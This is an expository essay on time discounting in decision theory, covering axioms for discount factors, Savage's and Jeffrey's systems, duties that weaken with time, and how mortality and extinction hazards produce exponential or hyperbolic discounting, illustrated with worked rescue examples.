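u(e·A) − u(e·B) = γ(e) · (u(A) − u(B))

The axiom requires that putting the same step e in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(e). Suppose a fair coin decides between future A, which saves four people, and future B, which saves one, and the agent can choose which of them to delay by an uneventful year. If γ is 1 for that year, the agent must be indifferent between delaying A and delaying B. Nora is indifferent, because she expects 2.5 lives saved either way. Dan, who discounts at 1% a year, would rather delay B, because the expected value is then about 2.495 instead of 2.480. He therefore violates the axiom with γ = 1 but satisfies it with γ = 0.99.

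Of the five axioms, only the fifth constrains how the agent weighs later outcomes, and it allows γ to equal 1 but not exceed it. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ could instead be any number from zero upwards, this axiom would be equivalent, given the other four, to a condition from earlier work by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh. Under that condition, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers e·A to e·B. This is stationarity applied to histories instead of dated goods, and it again allows the discount rate to be positive, zero or negative. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes γ at 1.

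Two papers that cite Pitis study variable discounting of the kind he defended. *AdaGamma* (2026) is about discount factors that depend on the agent's state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines attitudes to risk with general forms of discounting.

Pitis also proves that if an agent satisfies his axioms and always acts optimally, then for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a reward function that makes the agent's behaviour optimal in a standard model with that γ. An observer who sees only the agent's best choices therefore cannot work out its discount rate, because a steep rate and a slight one can both explain those choices if the rewards are adjusted to match. The models can differ on options that the agent never takes, and may rank these in the wrong order, so an observer who wants to know the rate has to learn how the agent compares plans that it would not choose.

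## Does it matter whether utility attaches to actions or to outcomes?

Perplexed also complained that Tyler attached utilities to actions. If utilities attach to actions, an agent might favour the present because of how it values its own actions. Its reason for helping now may then have nothing to do with when a life is saved.

Perplexed objected that expected utility is an average over possibilities, and asked whether attaching utilities to actions would mean giving each action a probability, multiplying it by the action's utility and adding up the products. Tyler answered that utilities are measures of satisfaction and can be attached to anything. He said most agents attach them to actions because they have to compare their possible actions to choose one.

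The example of the coastguard with one boat shows what is wrong with the calculation Perplexed described. The nearer wreck was worth 2 and the farther one 2.5. If there is a 70% chance that the coastguard will choose the nearer wreck, the average over actions is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 2.15. A hospital preparing beds might use that number, but it can't help the coastguard choose. The coastguard needs to compare 2 with 2.5, each of which is already an average over outcomes.

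Perplexed did not object to numbers of this kind. He said that in most economic analysis, the terminal utilities (those that an agent does not derive from anything further) belong to outcomes, and the utilities that actions acquire are usually instrumental. The two men therefore disagreed less than they seemed to.

### Savage and Jeffrey

The statistician Leonard Savage separated the two kinds of number in 1954. As *Decision Theory* explains his system, a state is a way the world might be in matters outside the agent's control, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Utility u belongs to outcomes, and expected utility U belongs to acts:

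U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Here f is the act, P(s) is the probability of state s, and f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state.

Suppose a rescue fund can either send a boat today to save three people, or build a lifeboat station that will save four people in fifty years if the harbour has not silted up by then. The fund thinks there is a 70% chance that the harbour will stay open, and it values lives equally whenever they are saved.

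| Act | Harbour stays open (70%) | Harbour silts up (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the boat | three saved in 2026 | three saved in 2026 | 3 |
| Build the station | four saved in 2076 | nobody saved | 2.8 |

Utility attaches to outcomes, which are the cells of the decision table, and expected utility attaches to actions, which are the rows. The fund sends the boat even though it values a life in 2076 exactly as much as a life in 2026.

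Savage's system works only if outcomes include everything the agent cares about. One of his axioms, State Neutrality, requires an agent to rank outcomes in the same order whichever state is actual. *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy cocoa or lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" has to include the weather. Similarly, "four people saved" has to include the year if the agent cares when people are saved, although adding the year changes nothing for an agent who doesn't.

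The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different system in 1965, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. "The fund builds the station" is a proposition, as is "it rains", and the agent can have both a probability and a desirability for each. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways in which it might be true:

Des(p) = Σ P(p_i | p) · Des(p_i)

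The propositions p_i divide p into mutually exclusive alternatives. If p is "the fund builds the station", the alternatives might be that it builds the station and four people are saved, and that it builds the station and nobody is saved. If these have desirabilities of 4 and 0, their probability-weighted average is 2.8, as in Savage's calculation.

Jeffrey's probabilities are conditional on the act, which makes some problems easier to describe. If building the station involved dredging the harbour, it would change the chance of the harbour silting up. Jeffrey could use the problem as it stands, but Savage would need different states, because his axioms are plausible only when the states are independent of the acts.

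Each p_i is a way for p to be true, so it includes the act. An agent can therefore prefer that four people are saved by the station it built rather than that the same four survive by luck, without assigning a separate utility to acts.

The average that Perplexed found so odd, 2.15, also has a place in Jeffrey's formula, as the desirability of "the coastguard goes to one of the wrecks". Philosophers disagree about whether agents can have probabilities for their own choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz thought them meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. But the coastguard does not use these probabilities to compare the two wrecks.

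*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong essay, warns against confusing a framework like Jeffrey's with a rule for choosing. One can combine his framework with evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, or with causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it brings about. The two rules disagree in some famous puzzles, but neither includes dates.

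### The test question under four assignments

Savage and Jeffrey agree about the original test question because both rescues are certain, so there is nothing to average. That answer depends on what the agent's utility function takes into account.

The simplest assignment bases utility on the number of lives saved, regardless of when they are saved. Three lives count as 3 and four lives as 4, so the agent saves the four. This agent cannot discount the future because its description of the outcomes does not distinguish a life saved today from a life saved later, so choosing that description already assumes temporal neutrality.

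If the outcomes are lives with dates attached, the agent can give those dates any weight. Nora still counts the later lives as 4, while Dan, who discounts at a rate of 1%, counts them as 2.43 and so saves the three earlier ones.

A utility function over whole histories can also take account of everything else that happens. Consider an agent who wants rescues to be spread evenly over time and values a history by adding up the square roots of the numbers saved in each decade, giving every decade the same weight. Suppose other people will save ten lives in the 2070s whatever the agent does. Saving three now gives √3 + √10, or about 4.89, while saving four in 2076 gives √14, or about 3.74, so the agent saves the three. If the other ten rescues happen in the 2020s instead, saving three now gives √13, or about 3.61, while saving four in 2076 gives √10 + √4, or about 5.16, so the agent saves the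 four.

Many people seem to care about patterns of this kind. *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) discusses a survey in which Shane Frederick asked people to choose between two policies. One would save 300 lives in the present generation and none in the next two, and the other would save 100 in each of the three. Eighty percent chose the second policy. Someone who only counted lives would be indifferent, and someone who added up lives but gave future ones less weight would prefer the first.

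Under the last assignment, the utility belongs to the act of rescuing. Perplexed agreed that this can make sense, and gave the example of someone who could lie or tell the truth but won't be believed either way. The consequences are the same, so a utilitarian would see no moral difference, but a follower of Kant could give the lie itself a negative utility. In the test question, an agent might give a utility of 1 to helping people who are in danger now and 0 to every other act. It would save the three, even if the alternative were to save four thousand in fifty years. No discount rate describes this agent, because no number of later lives would change its choice.

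| What has utility | Three now | Four in fifty years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 3 | 4 | four |
| Dated lives, at 1% a year | 3 | 2.43 | three |
| Whole history, ten others saved in the 2070s | 4.89 | 3.74 | three |
| Whole history, ten others saved in the 2020s | 3.61 | 5.16 | four |
| Act of helping those in danger now | 1 | 0 | three |

Attaching utility to actions does not settle the question, since a different agent could assign a utility of 1 to the act of saving each person and would then save the four.

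### The date of the act and the date of its effect

"Saving four lives in fifty years" can mean two things. The fund might act today by sealing a leaking waste store that would otherwise kill four people in 2076. Or it might keep its money until 2076 and then send a boat to rescue four people. Both acts prevent deaths in 2076, but the first takes place fifty years earlier.

An agent that attaches utility to outcomes and discounts them at 1% a year treats the two cases alike. If it attaches utility to acts and discounts those by the date on which someone performs them, it does not:

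| Later option | Value if discounting by date of effect | Value if discounting by date of act |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the waste store today | 2.43 | 4 |
| Send a boat in 2076 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

The three lives now are worth 3 on either method. So an agent that discounts by the date of its acts would seal the store, even though nobody benefits for fifty years. It would not save its money for the boat. If someone reports that they "discount the future", we need to know whether they discount by the date of the act or the date of the outcome.

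To send a boat in 2076, the fund must also rely on its future managers. Today it can only set money aside with instructions, which they may decide not to follow. The stipulation that both rescues are certain removes this risk from the test question, but the risk is a real difference between acting now and arranging to act later.

Health services face the second kind of choice when they buy expensive drugs. Lloyd considers a patented drug that will become much cheaper in ten years. A service with a fixed budget can buy it now, or save more people in total by waiting. James Wilson has argued that buying now is typically justified only if the benefits themselves are discounted by at least 3% a year. He considers such a rate implausible because it makes a benefit in a century worth less than 5% of a benefit today. Lloyd replies that a rate of 3% over the next ten years need not continue for a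 hundred.

### Duties that weaken with distance in time

Lloyd defends what he calls Robust Temporalism, the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save. This view sometimes requires us to save a smaller group of people instead of a larger one because the smaller group is nearer in time.

Lloyd's main example concerns a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker. She can deactivate one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should stop the first. If she discounted exponentially and otherwise valued lives equally, any rate above about 0.26% a year would lead her to do so. That threshold is less than half the rate needed to save the three in the test question.

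The distance that matters to Lloyd is the time between the choice and the harm. He is therefore concerned with the date of the effect, even though what weakens is a duty to act. In his notation, one should save n_s people at a distance of s years in preference to n_t people at a distance of t years if

Δ(s) · μ(n_s) > Δ(t) · μ(n_t)

where μ(n) is the strength of the duty to save n people from immediate death, and Δ is a discount factor on that duty.

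Δ measures how strongly one ought to act, not how good it is that someone survives, even though the formula looks like a discounted sum of lives. A father may think that the death of a stranger's child would be as bad as the death of his own, and still have a stronger duty to save his own. Similarly, a Robust Temporalist can hold that saving the 6,000 would be the better outcome but that the woman ought to save the 5,000. Lloyd uses this distinction to answer critics who cite another result from Frederick's survey, that 64% of people judged a death from pollution in a hundred years to be as bad as one next year. These people judged how bad the deaths are, so they could consistently accept a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one.

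No single choice by the woman would reveal whether she discounted outcomes or duties, but her hopes might. Suppose the bunker is empty and a faulty circuit is about to disable one missile at random. Nobody can intervene, so nobody has a duty to. Someone who discounts outcomes steeply enough should hope the circuit disables the first missile, whereas someone who discounts only duties can hope it disables the second.

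Duties also distinguish between causing a death and failing to prevent one. Some people have told Lloyd that the duty not to kill seems to weaken faster with time than the duty to save. A utility function that depended only on the number and dates of deaths could not discount killing and failing to save at different rates, because a death in 2076 would count the same whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. To allow different rates, the outcomes would have to include how each death came about.

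If duties are discounted exponentially at 1% a year and μ is proportional to the number of people, the duty to save one person today outweighs the duty to save a billion people about 2,100 years from now. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible, so he wants Δ to fall towards a level above zero. With Δ(t) = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.02t), for example, the four lives in fifty years count as 2.74, so one should save the three today, but a billion lives always count as at least half a billion, however distant they are.

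The floor leads to time inconsistency, as hyperbolic weights did for the rescue fund. With the same Δ, three lives a century from now count as 1.70 and four lives fifty years after that count as 2.10, so the agent ought to plan to save the four and later abandon the plan.

Lloyd accepts this and compares it to a man setting up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist, and he learns from a reliable oracle that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. He now has some moral reason to commit the foundation permanently to a museum of her discoveries, although he knows that his strongest obligations will later favour cancer research. The example makes it more plausible that a perfectly moral person might want to bind their future self. But in the example one marriage ends and another begins, so it doesn't show that time alone can change a duty.

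Lloyd suggests that nearness matters because it creates a special obligation, as friendship does. From a given moment, each person can influence only a certain region of space and time. The region we can influence now overlaps more with what people can influence next week than with what people can influence in seventy years. He thinks this shared area of concern strengthens our duties to one another. The suggestion is unfinished, since Lloyd has no general definition of the degree of overlap. It also does not cover beings without moral agency, such as animals, which have no duties and so no area of concern to share.

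### Can utilities on actions explain anything an agent does?

If any action can have any utility, every agent maximises some utility function, however erratic its behaviour. One such function gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Perplexed thought this would make decision theory about as useful as theology, because no action would be irrational.

Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes a similar objection. If we can interpret an action as maximising the agent's expected utility merely because the agent performed it, then the theory rules out nothing. Piper adds that the usual consistency axioms apply to preferences at a single moment. When someone appears to violate them over time, we can always suppose that their preferences have changed. A fund that saved the three in one year and chose the four from the same options a year later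 would therefore count as consistent in both years.

Utilities over whole histories have the same problem, as Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, pointed out on LessWrong in 2018. A robot that always twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it always twitches and 0 to the rest. Such a function is possible because a history includes the agent's actions. Shah concluded that an agent can maximise expected utility in this sense without pursuing goals as we usually understand them.

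This matters for discounting because a utility function made to fit a choice need not reflect any attitude to time. Suppose an agent saves the three today, and we assign that act a utility of 1 and the alternative a utility of 0. These numbers would fit the choice equally well if the agent discounted at 1%, preferred small boats or had tossed a coin. We can therefore say that this agent "maximises expected utility" without learning anything about whether it discounts.

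Tyler compared the objection to calling a universal computer useless because it can produce any prediction. He had a point that a single language for describing every agent is valuable, since it lets us compare agents and apply the tools of economics to them. But a universal computer gives a definite prediction only when it runs a particular program, and a utility function gives one only when we limit what it can depend on. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on how many lives are saved and when, is linear in lives, and is discounted exponentially. Then saving the three over the four shows that its discount rate is above 0.575%, so it would also prefer three lives now to four in a century. If each act instead has its own unrelated utility, we can't infer anything about the agent's next choice from this one.

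*Morality is not about willpower*, another LessWrong essay, treats utility functions as models that people construct to explain behaviour, and notes that adding parameters can make them fit as closely as one likes. This also makes the models easy to abuse, because each added parameter makes them harder to test against further choices.

Another response, from the philosopher John Broome, is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Someone might politely refuse the last apple in a bowl but take the same apple from a full one. "Taking an apple" and "taking the last apple" can then be different outcomes, because good manners are a reason to prefer one to the other. The robot has no such reason to prefer twitching. Broome's rule gives the theory content, but it relies on judgments about which preferences are rational, which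 many economists wanted to avoid.

Applying Broome's rule also requires first deciding whether a difference in date alone can justify a preference, so the rule can't settle that question. If it can't justify one, then "four saved now" and "four saved in fifty years" are the same outcome when everything else is equal, and built-in discounting is impossible. If it can, they are different outcomes, and an agent may discount.

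The economist Amartya Sen had a positive reason for including acts of choice in outcomes. In 1997 he distinguished a "culmination outcome", which is only the final result, from a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how the result came about and who chose it. A guest at a garden party may hope to get the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it, and would be happy if the host led them there, although they end up in the same chair either way. Sen thought that someone with such preferences could still be maximising, provided that the outcomes were comprehensive. We can also use these preferences to predict what the guest will do. They should hesitate to take the largest slice of cake, and if they grabbed it, that would be evidence against our description of them.

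How serious the emptiness objection is also depends on what a utility is. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, contrasts a formalist reading, on which a utility function only redescribes how an agent ranks its options, with a realist one, on which the strength of a preference is a fact about the agent's mind. On the realist reading, a function that gives 1 to every action a person performs will usually misdescribe that person, even though it fits their behaviour. The formalist can't make this reply and has to rely on restrictions like those above.

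Wedgwood warns against saving the axioms by defining "preference" so that they can't fail. If preferring A to B meant expecting more money from A, preferences would automatically be transitive and satisfy independence. But they would have little connection with rational choice, because it can be rational to buy insurance for more than its expected payout. Defining preference instead as whatever someone does guarantees a link with choice, but leaves nothing for utility to explain.

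### Do such utilities violate the independence axiom?

Tyler accepted that utilities detached from external outcomes don't fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern system. He said that they typically violate the independence axiom, and that one can simply discard the axiom. Another possible diagnosis is that they clash with Savage's assumption that any outcome can go with any state. Which diagnosis is right depends on how we describe the outcomes.

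In the example of the lie that nobody believes, lying and telling the truth lead to the same lottery if outcomes leave out the act. An agent who prefers honesty would then have to prefer a lottery to itself. No ordering allows this, so the problem arises even without assuming independence.

Tyler's diagnosis does fit an agent who dislikes taking risks with lives. Suppose it values an act at the expected number of lives saved, minus 0.5 if the act is a gamble. It prefers saving three people for certain (3) to an 80% chance of saving four (3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7). If the chances in both options are halved, with nobody saved otherwise, a 50% chance of saving three is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and a 40% chance of saving four is worth 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The agent now prefers the chance of saving four, which violates independence.

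The agent's preferences no longer violate the axiom if the description of each outcome includes whether the agent gambled, because saving three for certain and saving three by a gamble are then different outcomes. "Three saved without a gamble" has a utility of 3, "three saved by a gamble" 2.5, "four saved by a gamble" 3.5 and "nobody saved after a gamble" −0.5. Averaging these utilities gives the same four values as before.

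Savage's theorem, however, requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including those nobody could carry out. Broome calls this the Rectangular Field Assumption. With the new outcomes, there must be an act that leads to "three saved without a gamble" if a coin lands heads and "nobody saved after a gamble" if it lands tails, but such an act would both be a gamble and not be one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a similar difficulty because it requires preferences over all mixtures of the outcomes. So Tyler is right if outcomes leave out the attitude to gambling, and the alternative diagnosis is right if they include it.

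The difficulty goes beyond assigning utilities to actions. Schipper (2016) shows in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* that if states describe what every action would lead to, the set of all acts must include incoherent ones, whose outcomes contradict the states in which they occur. Dates alone can create the same contradiction. If one possible state is that humanity dies out in 2050, Savage still requires an act that saves four people in 2076 in that state.

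Joyce regards these nonsensical acts as the main problem with Savage's result, while James Dreier has argued that they matter less. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, criticise Savage's unstated assumption that for every outcome there is a "constant act" that produces it in all states. In 2018 they reduced the problem by showing that two constant acts are enough for essentially the same theorem. Jeffrey's system does not need the assumption at all, because it contains only propositions that the agent considers possible. Its main axiom, Averaging, is also weaker than independence. It requires only that, if two propositions exclude each other, the desirability of "one or the other" is not above both or below both.

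These repairs make it possible to give utility to acts without abandoning expected utility theory. They do not restrict how an agent weighs dates.

### Where derived discounting appears

Much of what Tyler and Perplexed said can be reconciled if outcomes have utility and acts have expected utility. Derived discounting lowers the expected utility of acts with distant effects, but it doesn't change the utility of the outcomes, which depends on the agent's values. For example, the rescue fund assigns a utility of 1 to a life in 2076, but building the station has an expected utility of only 2.8 because the harbour may silt up.

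Another fund might be certain that the station would save four people but discount lives at about 0.71% a year, so it would also value the station at 2.8. Changing the risk, as the LessWrong participant suggested, would show the difference between the two funds. If an engineer reported that the harbour was safe, the first fund would build the station, but the second would still send the boat.

This test assumes that we know what each fund believes. Given its assumptions, Savage's theorem recovers a single probability function from an agent's preferences, but the theorem Ethan Bolker proved for Jeffrey's system generally does not. In Jeffrey's system, the same preferences can fit different combinations of probability and desirability, so a fund might put a low value on a later rescue because it is less sure of the rescue or because it cares less about it. Joyce suggests also using the agent's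 judgments about which events are more likely as evidence.

The account also assumes that we have described the outcomes in enough detail. Take the man who would rather have his grandmother's inheritance now than when he is old. If the outcome is "receives the money in forty years", its utility is low and the discounting seems to be part of his utility function. If the outcome is "enjoys travelling at seventy-five", ageing makes that enjoyment less likely or smaller, and he can value equal enjoyment equally at every age. The discounting is derived under both descriptions, but only the second shows this. Savage requires complete outcomes, so we add detail until nothing further would change how much the agent cares. Jeffrey's theory has no such stopping point, because we can divide every proposition further, and each proposition's desirability already reflects the agent's doubts about the details.

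The account needs amending for actions that matter for their own sake. When an agent gives telling the truth a utility that doesn't depend on its results, that utility is one of the agent's basic values, just like the utility of an outcome. The same is true of a duty that weakens with time. A Robust Temporalist may value lives equally at all dates and still discount, for reasons unrelated to risk. The woman in the bunker would have the stronger duty to the first town even if she were certain that both missiles would fire and that she could stop either one.

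## When does the risk of not surviving act as a discount rate?

The first of Tyler's four causes of discounting was mortality, the risk of dying before a later good arrives. If that risk is the same every year, it produces exactly the exponential discount function that economists use.

### From a hazard rate to a discount rate

Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* uses an example to explain why an animal should discount a later meal. A blackbird is waiting for raspberries to ripen, but a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat them all. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they have not come yet.

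Let S(t) be the probability that the berries are still there at time t, and suppose that the hazard rate is a constant h. If the berries have lasted until t, the crows take them in the next short interval dt with probability h · dt. So S falls by h · S(t) · dt, which gives

dS/dt = −h · S(t), and since S(0) = 1, S(t) = e^(−ht)

If the berries are worth u to the bird whenever it eats them, and nothing if the crows come first, the expected utility of waiting until t is

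e^(−ht) · u + (1 − e^(−ht)) · 0 = e^(−ht) · u

An agent with a built-in discount rate of h would put the same value on berries that were certain to be there as the bird puts on berries the crows might take. The bird discounts only because of that risk, so it would stop if the crows left.

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, applied the idea to people who do not know how long they will live. In the version that Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, sets out, a consumer's expected lifetime utility is

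∫ s(t) · α(t) · u(c(t)) dt

where c(t) is consumption at age t, s(t) is the probability of being alive at that age, and α(t) is a weight for built-in discounting. The discount rate at any age is the hazard rate of death at that age plus the rate at which α falls. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses a version with no α, so the consumer in that paper discounts later enjoyment only for the chance of not living to have it.

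Mortality alone gives most adults a low discount rate. Bommier puts the American death rate at about 0.2% a year at age 40, and it stays below 1% until 60. Because the death rate rises with age, the resulting discount function is not exponential. Annuities can remove mortality's effect on saving. A fair annuity pays survivors an extra return equal to the death rate, because the insurer keeps the money of those who die. This cancels the extra discounting, so in the standard model with perfect annuity markets, mortality has no effect on how fast consumption grows with age.

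Ageing adds to the discount rate if people become less able to enjoy a good as they grow older. Someone whose capacity for enjoyment falls by 1% a year, and whose hazard rate is 0.2% a year, should discount at about 1.2% a year. In animals, ageing is also partly a result of discounting. Where predators or accidents may kill an animal at any time, natural selection tends to favour early reproduction even if it leads to decline later in life.

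### Extinction and the test question

Four people can be saved in fifty years only if humanity survives until then. Suppose that human extinction is the only thing that can prevent the rescue, and that the agent values lives equally at all dates.

The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, discounted later well-being by 0.1% a year to allow for the risk of extinction. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019) equates this with a chance of about 10% that humanity dies out by 2100, and reports that the astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's chance of surviving the century as low as one half. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord includes catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential without killing everyone, so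 treating his figure as a chance of extinction makes the discount rate too high.

| Chance of extinction per century | Hazard rate per year | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.00 | four later |
| about 10% (Stern Review) | 0.1% | 3.80 | four later |
| one in six (Ord) | 0.18% | 3.65 | four later |
| seven in sixteen | 0.575% | 3.00 | equal |
| one half (Rees) | 0.69% | 2.83 | three now |

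At a constant hazard rate, the 75% chance of surviving fifty years that the later rescue needs means a 9/16 chance of surviving a century, so saving the three is better only if extinction risk is above 7/16, or about 44%, per century. Ord's figure of one in six is too low, however the risk is spread over the century. Even if all of it fell within the first fifty years, the later rescue would still save 3.33 people on average.

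Mintz-Woo gives 0.42% a year as the rate corresponding to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, and this rate would favour the later rescue. But it is too low, because a constant annual risk of 0.42% produces only about a one-in-three chance of extinction over a full century.

Extinction would also cut short the lives of the three people saved today. If the hazard rate is constant, this does not affect the comparison, because people saved in 2076 would face the same risk after their rescue.

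### Whose survival matters

The chooser's own death matters only if the later good depends on the chooser being alive. Someone who seals the leaking waste store today saves four people in 2076 even if she dies next week, so her life expectancy gives her no reason to save the three instead.

Suppose instead that she is forty and insists on piloting the rescue boat herself in 2076. If she has a 30% chance of being alive and fit to pilot it at ninety, waiting saves only 1.2 people on average. Training a younger pilot would remove most of this discount. Mortality gives an agent a general reason to discount the future only if its utility depends on its own later experiences, as the consumer's does in Yaari's model, or if its plans will fail without it.

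The later rescue may also depend on a fund, a harbour and a boat. If the hazards are independent, the chance that none of them strikes is the product of the separate survival chances, so the rates add up:

e^(−h₁t) · e^(−h₂t) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t)

If the hazard rates are 0.1% for extinction, 0.3% for the collapse of the fund and 0.2% for the silting of the harbour, the total is 0.6%. Waiting then saves 2.96 people on average, so the three dangers together favour saving three people now, though none of them would on its own.

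### When the hazard rate is unknown

Nobody knows the hazard rate of extinction, and the uncertainty affects the answer as well as our confidence in it. Suppose that the fund thinks the total hazard is equally likely to be 0% or 1.2% a year. The average is still 0.6%, but the expected number of lives saved by waiting is now

4 · (½ · 1 + ½ · e^(−0.6)) ≈ 3.10

so the fund should wait. Compared with a known hazard of 0.6%, a hazard of zero raises the chance of lasting fifty years by 26 percentage points, while a hazard of 1.2% lowers it by only 19. The fund has to average the chances of survival, and the average of these is higher than the chance of survival at the average rate.

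The gap widens with time. Over 500 years, the chance of survival is 5% with a known hazard of 0.6% a year, but about 50% with the uncertain hazard, nearly all of it from the possibility that there is no hazard. Under the uncertain hazard, the fund's discounting is equivalent to a constant yearly rate of 0.51% over 50 years and 0.14% over 500.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this effect to explain why people and animals in experiments discount at rates that fall with delay. Suppose that the agent's probabilities for different hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* restates the calculation, which averages e^(−ht) over this distribution:

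D(t) = ∫ (1/k) · e^(−h/k) · e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function. With a mean hazard of 0.6%, the four later lives count as 4/1.3, or 3.08, and the break-even mean is about 0.67%. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that Sozou's hypothesis leaves out any dislike of waiting, because the value of a reward is simply its expected value.

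With k at 1%, the weights are 1/(1 + 0.01d), the same as those of the rescue fund that abandoned its plan to save four people in 2176 instead of three in 2126. That fund restarted the same curve every year. A fund that derived its curve from an unknown hazard would update its estimate as it survived, because lasting a century is evidence that the hazard is low. By 2126, its mean estimate would fall from 1% to 0.5% under Bayes' rule. Four lives saved fifty years later would then count as 4/1.25 = 3.2, which is more than three, so the fund would save the four as planned.

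Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's account can't explain why people change their minds. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, many would put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, because each week that passes without the task disappearing makes the hazard look lower and the later date less attractive.

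They are right that it doesn't explain the reversal, but it predicts the opposite only for some hazards. If one event would remove both options, as with the fund, the preference stays the same. If each option can disappear separately, at the same unknown rate, the survival of both is stronger evidence that the rate is low, and the agent does become more patient. If the fund's options could disappear separately in this way, the four lives would count as 3.43 in 2126.

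In Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation, the hazard rate can be known and constant, but the date on which a good will arrive is uncertain. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one bush, and crows pose a hazard of 10% a day at each. The raspberries are worth 3 and are due to ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 4 and are due to ripen on day 15. Each bush also has a 5% chance of ripening on each earlier day. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 1.78 and the raspberries 1.50. If neither has ripened or vanished by day 9, the blackberries have an expected value of 2.64 and the raspberries 2.73, so a bird that could choose again should switch to the raspberries.

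The bird changes its mind because it has lost much of the hope that the blackberries would ripen early, and this loss is greater for the larger meal. It is maximising the same expected utility throughout and has good reason to switch, though an observer might think it had become impatient. If a bird had evolved an urge to switch in such situations, following that urge would be a mistake only when the ripening dates were known.

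The mathematics of an unknown hazard also applies to an unknown interest rate. At an interest rate r, a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars now, but nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that economists should average the discount factors instead of the rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a dollar due in 100 years is worth about 19 cents now, the same as if the rate were known to be 1.7%. For a dollar due in 400 years, the equivalent rate is 1.2%.

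Weitzman proves that the rate approaches the lowest possible one by writing it as an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. Compound interest shrinks the weight of every higher rate relative to the lowest. The result requires differences between rates to persist, and he also assumes that the investment is small and that its uncertainty is unrelated to the state of the world. The corresponding calculation for hazards needs fewer assumptions, because the probability of survival is the probability-weighted average of the survival chances under each possible hazard. An agent that thinks there is a one in ten chance of no hazard at all will never give a distant life less than a tenth of the weight of a present one.

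### Risk aversion about a whole life

In Yaari's formula, a death rate of 0.2% adds only 0.2 percentage points to the discount rate. If a forty-year-old with that death rate discounts at 3%, the formula leaves 2.8 points to explain. Bommier shows that these need not come from a built-in preference for the present, because people may dislike risk to their lifetime total of well-being.

Suppose someone is certain to live through the next decade and has an even chance of living through the one after. Each decade is worth 10 to them, and they can add either 4 to the first or 8 to the second. The earlier bonus gives a lifetime total of 14 if they die after one decade and 24 if they live for two. The later bonus gives 10 or 28. Both average 19, so someone who cared only about the expected total would be indifferent. But choosing the later bonus means risking a life that is both short and poor.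 If utility is the square root of the lifetime total, the later bonus has to rise to about 10 to be as good as the earlier 4. The person therefore values the later bonus at about 0.4 of its size, which is less than their 0.5 chance of living to enjoy it.

Bommier's general model applies an increasing function φ to the undiscounted total. For a life that ends at time T,

U = φ(X_T), where X_T = ∫₀ᵀ u(c(t)) dt

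With a known lifespan this agent doesn't discount at all, because moving a good from one year to another leaves the total unchanged.

When the lifespan is uncertain, let d(T) be the probability density of dying at T. A little extra utility at time t reaches only those lives that last beyond t, and in each of them it raises U in proportion to the slope φ′(X_T). Its weight is therefore

W(t) = ∫_t^∞ d(T) · φ′(X_T) dT

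and the discount rate is the proportional fall of this weight:

−W′(t)/W(t) = d(t) · φ′(X_t) / ∫_t^∞ d(T) · φ′(X_T) dT

The hazard rate of death is the same expression without φ′. Suppose the agent is risk averse, so that φ flattens as the total grows, and being alive is worth something, so that the total grows with the length of life. Then the slopes in the denominator are smaller than the one in the numerator, and the discount rate is higher than the hazard rate. If φ is a straight line, the two rates are equal. Bommier also proves that the more sharply φ curves, the higher the discount rate.

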